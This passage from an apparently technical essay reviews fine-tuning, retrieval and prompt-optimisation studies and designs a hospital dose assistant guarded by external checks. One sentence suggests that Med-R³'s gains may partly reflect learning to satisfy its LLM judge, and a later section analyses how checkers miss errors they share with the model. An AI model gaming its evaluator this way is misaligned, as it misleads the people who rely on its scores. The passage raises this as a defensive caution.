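Their remedy, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), makes the training look like the later use:

1. For each training question, take the document that contains the answer and add four distractors, which are documents that do not help.
2. In some of the examples, remove the useful document and leave only distractors.
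3. Give a stronger model the question, the documents and the correct answer, and have it write out the reasoning, with word-for-word quotations from the useful document.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce this reasoning and the answer.
5. In use, retrieve the best-matching documents for each question and let the trained model answer from them.

Leaving out the written reasoning lowered scores considerably on some tasks. The HuggingFace score fell from 74.0 to 59.1, although the Torch Hub score rose slightly. Training on the useful document without distractors also gave poorer results. The best share of examples that kept the useful document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the questions.

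The hospital should change the second step. Removing the useful document from training examples forces the model to memorise the answer. This suits a fixed collection, but it would teach a dose assistant to give a limit it has not been shown. In those examples, the target answer should be a referral to the pharmacist.

RAFT's advantage is also narrower than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues tested on the same document collections they trained on and did not report how the RAFT model scores without documents, so the gain could come partly from what the model memorized in training. On the Wikipedia questions, untuned GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 41.5, ahead of RAFT's 35.3. A hospital that can use a stronger model should try that before any training.

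### Training a model to search

RAFT does not change the search program, but a deployer could also fine-tune the embedding model that finds the passages. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared training the embedding model and the language model separately, jointly and in two phases. All the strategies improved the answers about equally, but some needed considerably more computation than others, so a deployer can choose the one that needs the least.

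More recent systems let the model decide when to search and what to search for, and use reinforcement learning to improve those decisions. In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 10,500 medical questions in three stages. The first rewarded correct answers, reasoning that resembled worked examples, and at least three searches per question. The second rewarded finding authoritative documents (the strongest kinds of medical evidence scored highest) and using them in the reasoning. The third rewarded only the right format and a correct answer.

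Across nine medical tests, Qwen3 8B averaged 34.8 without training or search, 50.2 after supervised fine-tuning on the same material, and 62.1 after the three stages. Two general methods for training a model to search reached 51.9 and 53.5. The rewards interfered with each other when Lu and colleagues applied them all at once. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 53.3 that way, compared with 56.0 when they applied the rewards in stages. Lu and colleagues think that rewarding a model for its searches helps little if it cannot yet reason about a case.

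The main comparison does not include an untrained model with a search tool, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the documents alone. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers both during training and in the final tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that judge.

### Medical training and multi-step retrieval

The radiology study by Wind and colleagues comes closer to a four-way test. Four medically tuned models rose from 67% to 75% with the multi-step search, with individual gains of 7 to 10 points, but gained nothing from ordinary retrieval.

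Two of the four have a general version without the medical training, which allows the comparison of neither, either and both. The scores are correct answers out of 104:

| Pair of models and search | Neither | Search | Medical training | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, multi-step | 48 | 64 | 58 | 69 | −5 |
| 27 billion weights, multi-step | 68 | 79 | 74 | 84 | −1 |
| 4 billion weights, ordinary | 48 | 55 | 58 | 54 | −11 |
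| 27 billion weights, ordinary | 68 | 69 | 74 | 78 | +3 |

With the multi-step search, the combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains for the larger pair and somewhat below it for the smaller one. With ordinary retrieval, the two methods interfered with each other in the smaller pair, as they had on the HuggingFace commands. An interaction of five or even eleven could be chance with 104 questions, but the pattern is plausible because a small model has more trouble ignoring a poor passage.

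The quality of the retrieved text explains much of the gain. On the 48 questions with a fully relevant report, average accuracy across all 25 models rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 70%, calculated by subtraction from the overall results. When Wind and colleagues repeated the study with 65 board-exam questions, the models as a whole improved again, from 81% to 88%, but the gain for the medically tuned group was no longer significant (P = 0.238). The smaller set may have had too few questions to detect it. A hospital with a medically tuned model has good reason to try a careful search, but less reason to expect a gain of eight percentage points.

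### Prompts and weights trained together

Automatic prompt search, such as GEPA, and reinforcement learning can both improve the same model, and the order matters. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues alternated the two in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (May 2026). GEPA first revised a small pool of prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updated the weights six times on answers written under those prompts, and GEPA revised the prompts again for the changed model.

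The hardest task was checking claims that require facts from several documents. The two columns come from different test procedures, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Average of 4 answers, best point in training | Average of 8 answers, 221 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights and prompt | 2.6% | not given |
| Improved prompt only | 10.1% | 10.6% |
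| Reinforcement learning only | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| Prompt first, then reinforcement learning | 19.3% | not given |
| Reinforcement learning first, then prompt | not given | 19.3% |
| Both in alternation | 22.9% | 21.2% |

Tiwari and colleagues compare the alternating method's 22.9% with 18.7% for prompt optimisation followed by reinforcement learning. That second run peaked at 19.3% before ending at 18.7%, so the fairer gap is 3.6 points. Giving the prompt search as much effort as the alternating method used did not raise the score (18.5%).

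The prompt raised the original model's score by 7.5 points but added nothing after reinforcement learning, probably because training had already taught the model the same things. Alternating the two methods recovered some of the loss, but the combined gain was still 4.3 points less than the sum of the separate gains. A deployer's alternative to the combination would be reinforcement learning alone, which reached 16.4%. Tiwari and colleagues present the gains as complementary because the jointly trained weights scored only 11.6% with the original prompt, but those weights had been trained to work with other prompts.

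The jointly trained weights also did worse with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model, scoring 17.9% instead of 21.2%. Training had made good answers more probable in the context of the prompts in its own pool, and this prompt gave the model a different context. The prompt may also have included instructions for weaknesses that training had already fixed. It still beat the plain prompt by more than six points. A hospital whose supplier replaces the model also has a prompt written for a different model, and should reconsider the wording as well as retest it.

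The mathematics results illustrate how one method can depend on another. Almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from changes to the weights. Tiwari and colleagues had started from a model that followed instructions less well, and they suspect that it could not use the improved prompts, though they did not test this.

The alternating method matched reinforcement learning's best score on the claims task with 51% fewer trial runs, counting those used by GEPA. Few hospitals could use it because it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic score.

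### Hybrid clinical systems

Patel and colleagues class 11 of their 35 medical studies as hybrids and conclude that these systems did best on complex tasks. The label covers very different designs. For example, the stroke system whose accuracy fell from 99.0% to 79.1% did not search any documents. To build it, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stroke Diagnosis and Prediction Tool Using ChatGLM*, used LoRA to train a model with 6 billion weights on emergency records and added the radiologist's brain scan report to the text.

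| Patients | Accuracy | Strokes recognised | Other patients recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training data | 99.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 230 from the same hospital in another period | 95.5% | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| 105 from another hospital | 79.1% | 81.2% | 75.0% |

The fall at the other hospital may reflect the usual failure of fine-tuned models on unfamiliar patients, the loss of one of the model's main inputs, or both. That hospital's records came without imaging results, so Song and colleagues left imaging out of the input and added a different field on the nervous system. Testing the model on the first hospital's patients without their scan reports would have separated the two causes. Either way, the result is alarming for a deployer, because a system that depends on a scan report has to stop when the report is missing, and this one continued and missed almost one stroke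 in five.

The study shows that training helped. On the held-out cases, the untrained model was right 71.3% of the time with instructions alone and 78.4% with three similar cases as examples. The study does not show what the combination added, because Song and colleagues reported results only for the inputs that worked best with each approach.

Most of the other hybrids have the same gap in their evidence, at least as the review describes them. Experts' scores for a liver-cancer assistant's treatment plans rose from 4.2 to 6.5 after image analysis, guideline retrieval and a staged prompt were added, but the three were added together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. A system for diagnosing damaged jawbone scored 96.0%, compared with 88.4% for junior surgeons and 99.6% for senior ones. That comparison shows how well the system performs, but not whether a simpler one would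 have done as well. A skin-lesion system distinguished benign from malignant lesions with 93.3% accuracy on 4,452 outside images, which is better evidence of reliability than most hybrids have.

Gao and colleagues' study of surgical complications is more informative because it reported the gain from a better prompt separately from the later gain from training. Teams also tend to build hybrids for the hardest tasks, where nobody has properly tried a single method. The review therefore supports hybrids as workable designs but provides little evidence of how much of their performance comes from combining methods.

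### Why a hard limit needs an external check

If a prompt, a retrieved guideline and further training each removed nine in ten of the remaining overdoses, and their effects combined perfectly, an initial rate of 5% would fall to 0.005%. At 1,000 questions a day, that would still be an average of one overdose every 20 days. A program that compares the dose with the limit removes every overdose it can detect, however likely the model was to produce it.

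The same idea works for agents that take actions as well as answer questions. Panavas and colleagues, whose agents often broke their handbooks, cite recent systems that turn a written policy into fixed guards that can block an action before it happens. If the hospital later lets its assistant enter prescriptions, the guard belongs between the assistant and the prescribing system.

Many checks are language models, and the evidence on them conflicts. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features on 24 questions with two models. With only a check of whether the draft answer was complete, the system scored 4.31 out of 5, higher than every combination without that check. But *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry in a retrieval evaluation, dropped its post-draft repair stage because it lowered the entry's scores. In Levy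 and colleagues' tests, adding a checking loop to a strong search made answers slower and hardly more faithful. One possible reason is that a model asked to repair a good draft can damage it. For doses, the hospital should let a checker stop an answer but never rewrite it.

### Errors that the check shares

A check helps less when it fails on the same questions as the model. Let e be the model's error rate, s the share of its errors that the check cannot see, and c the share of the others that it catches. The errors that get through are

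e × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

If the model is wrong 5% of the time and the check catches 80% of errors, 1% of answers are errors that get through. If the check has the same weakness that caused half of the errors, it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so 5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 3% get through. The hospital would then see 30 wrong answers a day instead of 10.

A second check of the same kind would cut the rate from 1% to 0.2% if the errors were independent, but only from 3% to 2.6% with the shared blind spot. With that blind spot, no number of such checks can bring the rate below 2.5%.

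A check usually misses a model's error because both rely on the same information. A model that reviews its own answer still has the same wrong information about the drug, and a different model that reads the same withdrawn guideline will approve the same wrong limit. A program that uses the dose database avoids both problems but will repeat any mistake in the database. Adding a check with its own source of information is therefore more useful than improving one that shares the model's source.

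The hospital can measure the overlap by running the check on wrong answers that the assistant really gave. Invented errors, such as 40 grams in place of 4, are usually too obvious. In the example, the check would catch 80% of obvious errors but 40% of real ones. Fifty real errors are enough to tell these two rates apart. The hospital should also count false alarms, because a check that stops 2% of the 950 correct answers sends 19 needless cases to the pharmacist each day.

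### The assembled hospital assistant

Each requirement can now have a method, a test, and a fallback for when the method fails.

| Requirement | Method | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current local limit | a program finds the drug's row in the database and puts it in the context | 100 questions about changed limits, with and without the row | no current row: refer without calling the model |
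| Other guidance, such as kidney failure | search of current documents only | questions from staff, with the right passage known | no relevant passage: refer |
| Fixed format | an enforced output schema | a program inspects every field | show the database row without the model's text |
| Referral when patient data are missing | required fields in the question form, plus a short rule in the prompt | complete, incomplete and misleading questions in equal numbers | refer; add a small fine-tuned classifier if too many get through |
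| Refusals and manner | a finished model with RLHF | harmful requests and insistent users, with retrieval switched on | choose another model |
| No dose above the limit | a program outside the model | past errors, wrong units and planted overdoses | withhold the answer and alert a pharmacist |
| Traceable answers | a full log, and a check that the cited passage contains the figure | replay a sample every month | withhold answers whose figure is not in the source |

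When a nurse asks for a dose, the form requires the drug and any patient data that the drug's database row specifies. If the weight measurement is too old, the program refers the question at once. Otherwise it adds the row and any relevant passages to the context, and the model answers within the schema. The checker then compares the drug, dose, unit and weight with the hospital's records before the nurse sees the answer.

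The first version does not use fine-tuning. The form already catches missing patient weights more reliably than a trained model would, and fine-tuning the main model could disrupt its refusals. A classifier would become useful if nurses often use free text to describe something the form has no field for, such as a recent transplant.

The hospital should start with the database, the schema, the checker and a short prompt, and add the document search once those work. Each time it adds a part, it can compare the four versions from the beginning of this section. Some parts will turn out to be redundant. For example, if the form rejects questions without a weight, the rule about missing weights does nothing, and deleting it leaves the model fewer rules to follow.

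The fallbacks need staff. If 100 questions a day go to a pharmacist and each takes three minutes, that is five hours of work a day, including nights and weekends. Without someone to take the referrals, nurses will try to bypass them. The hospital also needs a plan for when the database is unavailable, which could be as simple as switching the assistant off and using the printed guideline.

A wrong limit in the database would still pass every automatic step, because the model and the checker both rely on the database. To catch this error, the hospital can have a second pharmacist enter each new limit separately, working from the committee's written decision. A program compares the two entries, and every question about that drug goes to a person until the entries match.
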